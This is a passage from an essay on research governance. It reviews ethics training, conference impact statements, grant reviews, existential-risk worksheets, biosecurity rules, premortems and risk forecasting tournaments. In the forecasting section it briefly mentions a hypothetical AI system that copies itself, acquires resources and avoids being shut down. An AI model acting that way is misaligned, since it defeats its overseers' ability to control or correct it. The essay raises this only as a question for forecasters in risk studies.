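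Ulnicane gives no example of an experiment that the group stopped or redesigned. There may have been some, especially as members could raise concerns in confidence, but the evidence about the group mostly concerns discussion and training. It is also unclear how well the group would have handled the existential risk in the 2018 article. Dual use concerns what people might do with a technology, but an AI system that escaped human control could cause a catastrophe even if nobody wanted to misuse it. A group that asked only about harmful users might never discuss this risk.

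The same gap could appear in other fields. The virus group might think carefully about terrorists and foreign armies but overlook an accidental release from a friendly laboratory. A working group on catastrophic risk would need to consider accidents, loss of control and dangerous combinations of research as well as misuse.

### What passed to EBRAINS

From 2020 the project concentrated on EBRAINS, a permanent European service that gives scientists access to brain data, models and computers. This was a good moment to think about misuse, because many more people would soon be able to use the tools. The ethics staff adapted their compliance procedures for the new organisation, and a task force wrote an ethics and society vision, which the board of directors adopted. The task force also outlined a committee to advise EBRAINS on putting the vision into practice. By then the project no longer included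 the Foresight Lab, which had specialised in looking ahead, although EBRAINS had yet to open to the wider world.

Stahl now thinks that the team should have made a "laundry list" of ethical issues that the project might raise. They had considered making one at the start, but dropped the idea because the list could have been endless. Most of the problems they met over the ten years were familiar from earlier research, and even the new ones developed slowly, so past issues were a good guide to future ones.

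A list would save time with problems such as consent and privacy, but a team would have to add existential risk to it deliberately. One advantage over open-ended reflection would still be that someone had to go through every item, including those that most of the scientists thought far-fetched.

The staff also left behind 17 training modules, on subjects from data governance to foresight and dual use. They had hoped for 150 participants, and six months before the training was due to end they had about 255, 70% more. About half of the participants usually answered the feedback surveys, and more than 90% of the answers were positive. But the surveys measured satisfaction, and satisfied participants may not have changed their experiments. George Ogoh, who describes the training in Bitsch's anthology, expected that future EBRAINS users would struggle to find the modules or see why they mattered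 unless somebody directed them to the modules or required them to take part. The ethics team that had taught the courses would no longer be there to do this once the European funding ended.

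## Requirements set by conferences, universities and governments

The Human Brain Project's training reached a few hundred people who had chosen to take it. A requirement also reaches researchers who would not volunteer, because a funder, a conference or a government can make them consider possible harms before giving them something they want. How much they can still change about their research depends on when the requirement applies.

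| Requirement | When researchers meet it | What they risk by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review | After a funder has chosen a proposal, before it pays | The grant |
| US policy on dangerous biological research | In the proposal, and again if the work takes a dangerous turn | Federal funding |
| Impact statement or checklist at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | When they submit a finished paper | Publication, though a thin answer rarely costs anything |
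| Worksheets on existential risk from AI | Whenever they choose | Nothing |

The only entry that deals explicitly with existential risk is also the only voluntary one.

### The impact statements of 2020

In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and several colleagues proposed that peer reviewers should make authors discuss the harms of their work as well as its benefits. The NeurIPS conference adopted a version of this idea in 2020, requiring everyone who submitted a paper to describe its possible positive and negative effects on society. Researchers with very theoretical papers could write that the requirement did not apply.

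*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes the possible benefits and risks of requiring researchers to write broader impact statements. Researchers know their own methods well, so they might notice uses and technical weaknesses that regulators would otherwise discover years later. Some might change the direction of their research, and disagreements between statements could show where a risk needed more study. But researchers might also write shallow statements, resent having to write them, or conclude that ethics is something to add at the end. The statements might also make readers feel safer than they should. This danger matters most for existential risk, because a reassuring paragraph could make later reviewers less careful.

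Several teams then examined what authors had written. For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021), the first author read statements in random order and grouped passages into themes, and all three met regularly to check the groupings. They stopped after 300 of the 1,899 statements, when further reading was adding little, and counted how many of the 300 mentioned each theme.

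| Theme | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and working life | 6% |
| Media and misinformation | 6% |

Efficiency ranked first partly because many authors treated a faster algorithm as a benefit without explaining how it would help anyone. Nearly two-thirds of the statements mentioned who might feel the effects. Only about a tenth mentioned when they might occur, and these rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects from later ones.

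Catastrophic risk was not among the themes. Some statements may still have mentioned it, because the smallest category with a published count covered 17 statements and a rarer topic might not have had its own category. Some authors wrote about malicious users, and one team conceded that its method, like any other in its field, could have military uses. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) counted words across all 1,898 statements in their dataset. The 30 most common words about social effects include "privacy" (403 uses) and "safety" (202), but none about extinction or catastrophe. Neither study reports how often statements mentioned catastrophic risk. The rate was probably low, and anyone could check by searching the statements, which are public.

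### Failures of imagination

The requirement relied on authors being able to picture the harm their work might do. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, doubted that they could after reading 35 of the papers before the conference. They took the phrase "failures of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for predictions that go wrong because people's picture of the future is too poor.

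Some authors blamed any future harm on careless engineers or ill-intentioned users. Others treated a technical advance as a social benefit, or assumed that theoretical work could do no damage. One team wrote that a failure of its method would "not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". In the better statements, authors named several groups who might be affected, described particular failures, or admitted that they did not know.

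Boyarskaya and her co-authors also criticised statements in which researchers counted only war, government misuse or mass disaster as harm, and so overlooked injuries to individuals. Several researchers had written that their work was academic and posed no foreseeable risk to defence or security. They had considered large-scale danger but apparently ruled it out quickly.

Boyarskaya and colleagues suggest asking who could be harmed, how those people come into contact with the system, and in what circumstances. These questions are better suited to problems like biased hiring software than to extinction risks. When a danger threatens everybody, it is easy to say who could be harmed but hard to trace a believable route from one paper to the catastrophe, and an author working alone before a deadline is badly placed to do so.

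### Signs that authors wrote late and quickly

Most authors seem to have written their statements after finishing the research. Nanayakkara and colleagues infer this from the way authors looked back on completed work, and note that the conference announced the rule when many projects were already well advanced. The first year was therefore a poor test of whether researchers would plan differently if they knew about the rule from the start.

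In a survey of 50 researchers that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. The average statement was 169 words long, and 10% of papers had in effect opted out. Among theory papers the share was 25%, so the other 75% included a statement even though the organisers had said they did not have to.

At the other extreme, the OpenAI team that built the language model GPT-3 wrote 4,337 words on misuse, fairness and energy use, much more than the conference required. Some of its members had worked mainly on these questions, so the team would probably have considered them without the requirement.

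NeurIPS also let reviewers flag papers for ethical concerns. The organisers sent 13 technically strong papers to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors rewrote the impact section or removed problematic data. This review had more force than the statement alone, but it could hardly affect completed experiments.

### From a statement to a checklist

The organisers dropped the compulsory statement in 2021, after hearing from authors who wanted more guidance and flexibility. They replaced it with a checklist on responsible research, which included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. The conference allowed an extra page, which authors could use for other material instead.

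Other conferences made their own rules. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues, 2023) describes how the machine-learning conference ICML expected researchers to justify risky choices and explain how they might reduce the harm. ICLR, another large conference, only encouraged an ethics statement. A leading language-processing conference required a discussion of limitations but left the discussion of social impact optional. Conferences devoted to responsible AI had no explicit requirement of this kind, perhaps because people in that field assume their work is beneficial.

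NeurIPS still had a checklist in 2026, and ethics flags had become much more common at ICLR, where reviewers flagged 107 submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers could choose among six categories of concern, including harmful applications, fairness, and privacy, security and safety. A reviewer could flag a catastrophic risk under one of these, but only if they had thought of the risk themselves.

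### Holding back the grant

Funders can ask about harm much earlier, while the project is still a plan, but the answers may not be useful. In a British pilot that Prunkl and colleagues describe, nanoscientists who applied for grants had to list any environmental, health or social risks of their work. Very few discussed effects on the environment, and none discussed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields.

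Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review provides those specialists. Because institutional review boards do not consider long-range effects on society, most AI projects had no such review. The university began the scheme in 2020 with an AI institute that gives grants to its researchers. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the steps:

1. Applicants attach a short statement to the grant proposal. They name the most serious risks to society, to groups within it and to the world, and explain how the design of the project will reduce them.
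2. The institute judges the proposals on scientific merit as usual and passes on those it would like to fund.
3. A panel from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy, history and anthropology reads the proposals and statements.
4. If the panel has concerns, it sends questions and suggestions to the applicants, who reply and revise their plans. It may point out a new risk or help them find a collaborator.
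5. The panel sends its recommendation to the institute, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

The panel can recommend against a grant, but it mostly tries to improve projects, which suits an early check that will raise many false alarms.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for further discussion with the applicants for all the large grants and 29% of the small ones. The most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, dual use, and unrepresentative data. In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all the respondents were willing to go through it again. The Stanford Daily gives a figure of 67% for the teams behind the 16 grants that went through further discussion. The higher figure could mean that talking with the panel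 influenced researchers more than filling in the form did, but with so few grants the difference could easily be chance.

These numbers are encouraging for a mandatory process, but they are self-reports from people who wanted more grants from the same institute, and "influenced" could mean anything from a new research question to an extra paragraph about data.

By November 2024, the scheme had grown to cover more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter in which Stanford HAI (2024) urged the US National Science Foundation to add similar questions to its own grant process. The panel had raised or discussed bias in 80% of the AI institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60% and privacy in 45%. The letter gives no figure for catastrophes or loss of control.

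In one project described in the letter, a team planned to build software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the form, the researchers read its examples of risks and realised that somebody could use their tool to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel thought this too weak for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The researchers then consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for help. The panel's organisers responded by developing a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

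The Stanford team learned of the danger from a form before receiving any money, while the drug designers in North Carolina noticed much the same danger only after years of work. This is one of the clearest cases of a requirement sparing researchers a later shock about their own work. It is less clear how much safer the tool became, since a notice about proper use will not deter someone looking for poisons.

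The same approach could cover existential risk if the form included an example of it and someone on the panel knew the subject. The toxicity researchers noticed the danger because the form gave them something to compare their project with. If a form's examples are all about bias and privacy, researchers will mostly think of those risks.

### Worksheets about existential risk

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives AI researchers a way to consider extinction directly. It examines 29 areas of technical research that might help humanity survive advanced AI. Each area has a note headed "Consideration of Side Effects", because even helpful research could do damage if people used it carelessly or too soon. The paper includes areas with possible bad effects because excluding them would have left almost nothing to write about.

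Critch and Krueger wanted to help change the habits of their field. They quote Hecht and his colleagues, who compared computer scientists to doctors who write about the benefits of a treatment and ignore its side effects. Critch and Krueger's notes on possible harms are a good example of how to write about harm without predicting it. But the notes concern whole areas of research, and they were intended for readers who already had some interest in human extinction. A researcher would still have to work out how a note applied to a particular experiment.

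*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) provides a worksheet of 15 questions, some answered in writing and some by ticking boxes. In the first part, researchers explain how their work might make future AI safer. They name the hazards it would reduce directly and any indirect benefits, such as cheaper safety features or better monitoring. They also consider whether competition would tempt companies to leave their method out.

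In the second part, authors compare the gain in safety with the gain in general capabilities, meaning how well a system reasons, plans and performs ordinary tasks. Suppose two new methods both make a model better at recognising unfamiliar situations, and one also makes it more capable at everything else. Both would score well on a safety test, but the more capable model could do more damage, so Hendrycks and Mazeika want authors to measure both effects. They also ask authors to argue against their own work by describing how it might bring existential risks closer.

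They illustrate this with an influential paper on adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it. They argue in their answers that the method could make it harder for a future AI to exploit flaws in its instructions. They tick the box for competitive pressure because the method makes training more expensive and reduces accuracy on normal inputs. They also mention, as a point against the method, that later work had used it to improve language models.

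Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the worksheet for people who already work on safety. The GPT-3 paper is a harder test. It was unusually influential, but it had an ordinary aim, which was to build a more capable model. Its authors might have answered some of the questions like this:

| Question, in short | A plausible answer for GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| How is the work meant to reduce existential risk? | It isn't. The aim is a model that can learn many tasks from a few examples. |
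| How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | It doesn't. |
| How might it hasten general capabilities or existential risks? | It shows that a much larger model learns new tasks more easily, so other developers may build larger ones still. |
| Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? | Yes, including translation and answering questions. |
| Does it help with general goals such as prediction, text generation or scaling? | Yes. |
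| Does general cognitive ability strongly predict the same skills in people? | Probably, for skills such as reading comprehension. |

The third answer is the most useful. The GPT-3 team's impact statement focused on what people might do with the model and what it cost to run. The worksheet would have made the team consider what its competitors would do after reading the paper. AI companies later built much larger models.

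The exercise also exposes two weaknesses in the worksheet. Researchers would give the same answers for nearly every paper on AI capabilities, whether it improved a model slightly or transformed the field, because the worksheet has no question about the size of the effect. It also has no rule for what to do about a worrying answer. Hendrycks and Mazeika sensibly say that no single answer is decisive, but a team could describe how its paper might speed up a dangerous race and then publish it immediately.

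Timing is also a problem, because Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the worksheet for analysing research papers, which researchers usually write after the experiments. They cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. A group could easily fill in the worksheet at the proposal stage instead. The virus group from the earlier example would only need to replace "general capabilities" with the ability of a virus to spread or kill.

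Institutions show little sign of having adopted the worksheet. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in five examples, at least one for a paper of their own. The conference rules that Olteanu and colleagues described a year later contained nothing like it, and neither did Stanford's 2024 list of common risks. Individual authors may well use it, but those who do were probably already worried about existential risks.

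### Rules for dangerous biology

American rules on dual-use research, which grew out of disputes such as the one over the altered flu viruses, come closest to making scientists look for risks of global catastrophe during their work. In May 2024 the White House science office published a single policy to replace several older ones. It applied to institutions that receive federal money for life sciences research and divided risky work into two categories. The first covered experiments with listed pathogens and toxins when scientists could reasonably expect certain dangerous results, such as making an agent more harmful or resistant to treatment. The second covered work likely to produce or use a pathogen with an increased potential to cause a pandemic.

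Under this policy, the principal investigator makes the first assessment when proposing the project and must keep watching for changes throughout. A committee at the institution checks the assessment. If the work falls into either category, the institution and the federal funder must agree on a plan to reduce the risk before the work goes ahead. A higher level of government also reviews work in the pandemic category.

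The 2024 policy differs from an impact statement or a grant review because its duty continues while the research is under way. The virus group might honestly propose a harmless project and then find, eighteen months later, that one of its altered strains spreads unusually well. An ethics panel that had approved the proposal would never hear about it. The policy would require the principal investigator to report the change while the group could still stop.

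However, the policy depends heavily on that investigator, who will not report a danger they don't recognise and usually wants the project to continue. A list of known pathogens is also little help with new threats such as mirror bacteria. The policy encouraged but did not require oversight of purely computational research, so it would have put little pressure on a company like that of the North Carolina drug designers, even if it had taken federal grants.

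On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It concerned "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly, work that makes a disease-causing agent more harmful or transmissible. Trump told agencies to end funding for this work in countries such as China and Iran, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Scientists who broke the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. The White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

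A suspension can prevent a dangerous experiment more reliably than a form can, because it does not rely on the researcher's judgement. It is also much less precise. When scientists do not know exactly which experiments a rule covers, some will abandon safe and useful work on vaccines, and others will word their project descriptions to avoid attention. Harsh penalties also encourage concealment, because an investigator who notices something worrying halfway through a project has less reason to mention it if the report might end the laboratory's funding. A policy that relies on scientists to report unexpected findings should make it safe for them to do so.

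### Whether researchers merely tick the boxes

The most common objection to all these requirements is that researchers will do the minimum. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) supported impact statements but warned that they could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. UK Research and Innovation had a similar worry and dropped the separate impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself.

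Nishi and his co-authors provide the best evidence for the objection. They found 1,857 papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds and that were then rejected or withdrawn. They matched 446 of these with a later public version and compared the two versions to see what the papers' authors had done about the concern.

| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
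| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In some of the 76 papers with real changes, the authors had removed personal identifiers, added safety tests or restricted access to data. In the other 370, the research that had worried the reviewer stayed as it was. The team also read the complete reviews of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Of the three authors who agreed to an interview, one described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared it to a coin flip.

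The 17% could overstate or understate the effect of the flags. Some authors may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. But the team could not match three-quarters of the rejected papers with a later version, and these would include any project that a group gave up because of an ethical concern. If 100 groups had done so, the share that responded would rise from 17% to 32%. For existential risk, these missing papers matter more than the others, because abandoning the work may be the right response. The figure also leaves out papers that ICLR accepted, although their authors had the strongest reason to satisfy the reviewers.

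This 17% and Stanford's 58% don't show that early review works three times as well, because the Stanford researchers judged their own projects, whereas Nishi's team judged other people's. Authors who had added a paragraph about harms might well have told a survey that the reviewer had influenced them. Still, the difference is in the expected direction. The Stanford applicants had not yet collected their data, and they could not get the money by waiting for another panel. A rejected author can send the same paper to a new conference, where the reviewers may never learn of the earlier concern.

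Nishi and colleagues therefore recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper. They also suggest that conferences review the ethics of a project before the authors carry it out. The Montreal institute similarly suggested that before starting a project, researchers publish the results and social effects they expect, much as many psychologists now publish their plans in advance. For dangerous work, it would be wiser to give this document to a funder in confidence, since a public list of the worst harms a method could cause is an information hazard.

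Box-ticking also takes time, though not much. Prunkl and her co-authors report over 11,000 submissions to NeurIPS in 2020. If each statement took an hour to write, the total would be about six years of one person's working time. That would be worthwhile if it led a single team to drop a truly dangerous project. But most of those hours would have gone into papers with no plausible route to a catastrophe, and Olteanu and her co-authors warn that piling up requirements can discourage people from taking any of them seriously. It would be a better use of time to ask everyone one short question about catastrophic risk, and then properly review the work of the few who cannot confidently answer no.

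Some researchers would answer no without thinking. A funder could estimate how many by having an outside specialist review a random sample of the proposals with a "no" answer. Stanford is well placed to try this, because its staff already record the risks and safeguards in every proposal, along with the panel's comments. The staff could also compare the original plans with what the teams later did, to learn how often "influenced the design" meant a different experiment.

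## Experiments on helping people foresee harm

Most of the Stanford researchers who answered the survey felt that the ethics review had influenced their projects. But they had all gone through it, so nobody could see what they would have planned without it. A controlled experiment allows that comparison by randomly assigning people to receive different prompts or none. Psychologists and computer scientists have run such experiments with students, engineers and software developers. They usually counted the problems people thought of, less often checked whether those problems were serious or likely, and hardly ever checked whether anybody changed a decision.

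### Imagining that the plan has already failed

In prospective hindsight, people imagine that an outcome has already happened and then explain why. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington compared people who explained an event as if it had certainly happened with people who explained an event that might happen. Collins's *The premortem* reports that the first group gave about 30% more reasons. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were good.

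The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem, a procedure for project teams based on this idea. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member separately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally leave out to be polite. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have shared them all, and the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

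Klein, in *Performing a Project Premortem*, wrote that prospective hindsight increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". As Collins points out, this overstates the 1989 result, which was about how many reasons people gave, not whether they were correct. If the virus group from the earlier example thought of 13 ways its project could fail instead of 10, the three extra ones might all be about late deliveries rather than harm.

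Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. They asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of several methods. By Collins's account, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. After the students suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

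Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than people had thought. The students were judging a plan on paper, so the experiment could not show whose confidence was most accurate. The later rise in confidence could also be a problem, because a team that has just thought of a safeguard may feel safe before anyone has tested it.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's response to a security breach. In a second experiment, doing the premortem in a group rather than alone made no significant difference, but the 43 students were too few to rule out a moderate one. If larger studies also found no difference, a doctoral student could get some of the benefit without persuading a reluctant supervisor to take part.

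Gallop, Willy and Bischoff came closer to measuring quality in 2016. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a fuse that would go off near its target instead of on contact. A panel of senior academics judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. According to Collins, the premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more useful changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the serious problems that people had missed in the real project on which the scenario was based.

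This is the best evidence that a premortem can produce better ideas as well as more of them. There can have been only about 17 to 25 teams, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The panel could also compare each team's list with what later went wrong, which nobody can do with a list of routes to human extinction.

### Whether people then change the plan

Ten teams developing computer games held premortems early in a year-long project. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, report that the teams found an average of 17.8 reasons why their game might fail and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Teams often worried that their game was too complex, for example that it had too many levels, but few scaled back their designs.

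Without a comparison group, Roose and her co-authors could not tell how many teams would have simplified their games anyway. The result still suggests a weakness that matters for dangerous research. A team can often add a safeguard without giving anything up, but to simplify a project it has to drop something it wanted to do. If the virus group's best response to a danger were to drop its main experiment, a premortem might instead lead it to keep the experiment and write a longer safety plan.

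Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, did measure whether people took action, in three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined doing badly and explained why. Depending on the experiment, others imagined doing well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no such exercise. The premortem reduced overconfidence but made no difference to whether people took steps to improve their results, such as doing more research.

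It also led people to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. This may have been fair for basketball predictions, but people have more influence over their health goals. A research group could make the same mistake by blaming an imagined pandemic entirely on terrorists and careless governments, much as some AI researchers blamed future users in their impact statements. The leader could guard against this by asking each person to name at least one cause that the group could remove.

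Practitioners are more enthusiastic about premortems. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and credited the technique with greatly improving the teams' ability to identify risks. The review was not a controlled experiment, but it shows that busy technical teams will keep using the method for years.

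### Showing developers the harm as they work

A premortem depends on what its participants already know. Farsight, a tool for people who build applications on large language models, supplies ideas from other sources. When a developer writes a prompt (the instructions that tell the model what to do), Farsight displays a symbol that warns of possible risks. Clicking it opens news reports of related AI incidents, along with possible uses and harms written by a language model. In the full version, the developer can also explore and edit a diagram that branches from uses to the people affected and then to the harms.

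Before finishing the tool described in *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people at Google who wrote such prompts. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harm while writing them. The team then ran an experiment with 42 other Google employees, of whom half were software engineers and only four were AI researchers.

Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing harms that an email summariser might cause. They then examined software for detecting toxic text, using the full Farsight, a simpler version, or a written guide that combined existing advice. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser without help. The team randomly assigned 14 people to each tool.

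On the last task, people who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms than on the first, and people who had used the simpler version listed 3.00 more. Those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer. The Farsight users had apparently learned something they could apply without the tool, at least a few minutes later. At first, most participants looked for harms by starting from technical failures, such as an inaccurate summary. After using any of the three tools, more of them started from the people who might use the product and what they might do with it.

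Seven specialists, who didn't know which tool each participant had used, rated the harms as no more likely or severe on average than before. But the raters hardly agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, three of them rated the likelihood that a wrong summary would harm journalists' reputations as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. The average ratings are therefore poor evidence of whether quality stayed the same or improved.

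Wang and colleagues did not test whether people went on to build safer products. One participant said they would reconsider whether the feature was worth developing, and others thought of safeguards, such as human review before a platform removes a post. But one felt anxious about misuse they could do little to stop, and another warned that people have a limited "empathy quota", which a tool could use up without achieving anything. People who often get warnings they can't act on may learn to ignore them. A prompt about a danger as large as extinction should probably include something the researcher can do that week, such as calling a named biosecurity adviser.

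Farsight would also need changes before it could help with existential risk. There is no obvious way for an email summariser to cause a catastrophe, and a database of past incidents has no examples of human extinction. A language model could still suggest how a catastrophe might happen, but developers might dismiss the suggestion. Some of Farsight's users rejected the idea that scammers might use a maths tutor to explain fraudulent investments, even though this is much more plausible than human extinction.

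Language models might also help researchers judge whether a worrying method would work at all. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models predicted the results of AI research ideas from published papers. Without special preparation, leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than random guessing. Today's models are much stronger and might well do better. But a method can work as intended and still be dangerous, so predicting whether it will work is not enough. A more direct test of whether models help people foresee harm would give some researchers a model's list of possible harms before they designed an experiment, then compare their designs with those of researchers who had no list.

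### Why a longer list can distort judgement

Thinking of a danger and estimating its probability are different tasks, and an exercise that helps with the first can interfere with the second. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an experiment from 1977 in which people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and then explained why a patient might later have done a particular thing, such as joining the Peace Corps. They knew that the event was hypothetical, but explaining it made them think it more likely. Later researchers found the same effect with elections and sports results.

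A premortem about an engineered pandemic could therefore make the pandemic seem more likely without providing any evidence that it is. This resembles Nordmann's complaint that people turn an "if" into a "then". In their own three experiments, Hirt and Markman found that the bias shrank when people also explained a second outcome, which had to be plausible but did not have to be the opposite of the first. After its premortem, the virus group could explain why its method might prove harmless, or never work well enough for anyone to use. Foresight exercises that explore several futures may likewise produce less bias than exercises that explore only the worst one.

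Lists can also make people underestimate whatever is missing from them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a study in which hospitality managers estimated the probabilities of possible causes of a problem. When the researchers removed six of the twelve causes, the probability of those six should have moved to "all other", but very little did. By the same reasoning, a form that mentions privacy and bias but not loss of control could lead AI researchers to give loss of control too little weight, even if it has a box marked "other".

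These biases matter less when researchers can take a small precaution, such as switching to a weakened strain, than when the only remedy is to abandon a promising vaccine.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to get better probabilities was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurately predicting events in the near future.

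*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. Experts and superforecasters first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then worked in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally considered another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and also written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce estimates both groups could accept.

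The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. The institute's report gave medians of about 6% and 1% for extinction from any cause. The experts' figure for AI is fairly close to the 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey, although that question also covered permanent disempowerment.

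Four months of paid debate brought the groups little closer together. The hope was that they would converge on good predictions, but, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* puts it, "They didn't." Their medians for AI differ about eightfold, so at least one group must have been badly wrong, and the debate did not reveal which. The participants had agreed to spend months on the subject and could win prizes for doing it well, so a research group that discusses extinction for one afternoon is unlikely to produce a more reliable number.

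The tournament was not a controlled test of debate, because no separate group made the same forecasts without discussing them. It shows how little people changed their forecasts, but not whether those changes made the forecasts more accurate.

### A closer look at the disagreement about AI

The institute then ran a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried participants, all experts, gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. Because of this selection, the figures do not represent experts or forecasters in general.

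The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. Neither side moved much towards the other during the study.

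The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%, so much of their dispute was about when AI might do severe damage. The sceptics' low figure for 2100 is less reassuring as a result, because preventing a danger can take decades.

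### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the outcomes that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
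|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were not independent, because the same general advances in AI contributed to all of them. If they had been independent, multiplying the probabilities would make the whole set about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The true advantage is much smaller, but the results still favour the experts on the speed of AI progress.

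Both groups of forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue.

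Combining forecasts helped more. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical member's, though not clearly more accurate than the trend rule. A laboratory could easily use this method by having each member estimate a risk privately before the group discusses it, then taking the median. However, the evidence comes from short-term questions, and a median cannot correct an error that most of the group shares.

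The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so their track records don't show whose long-term estimates to trust. Even the experts' better results on AI progress do not show that their 3% estimate was right, because someone can correctly predict how capable AI will become and still misjudge whether it will kill everyone.

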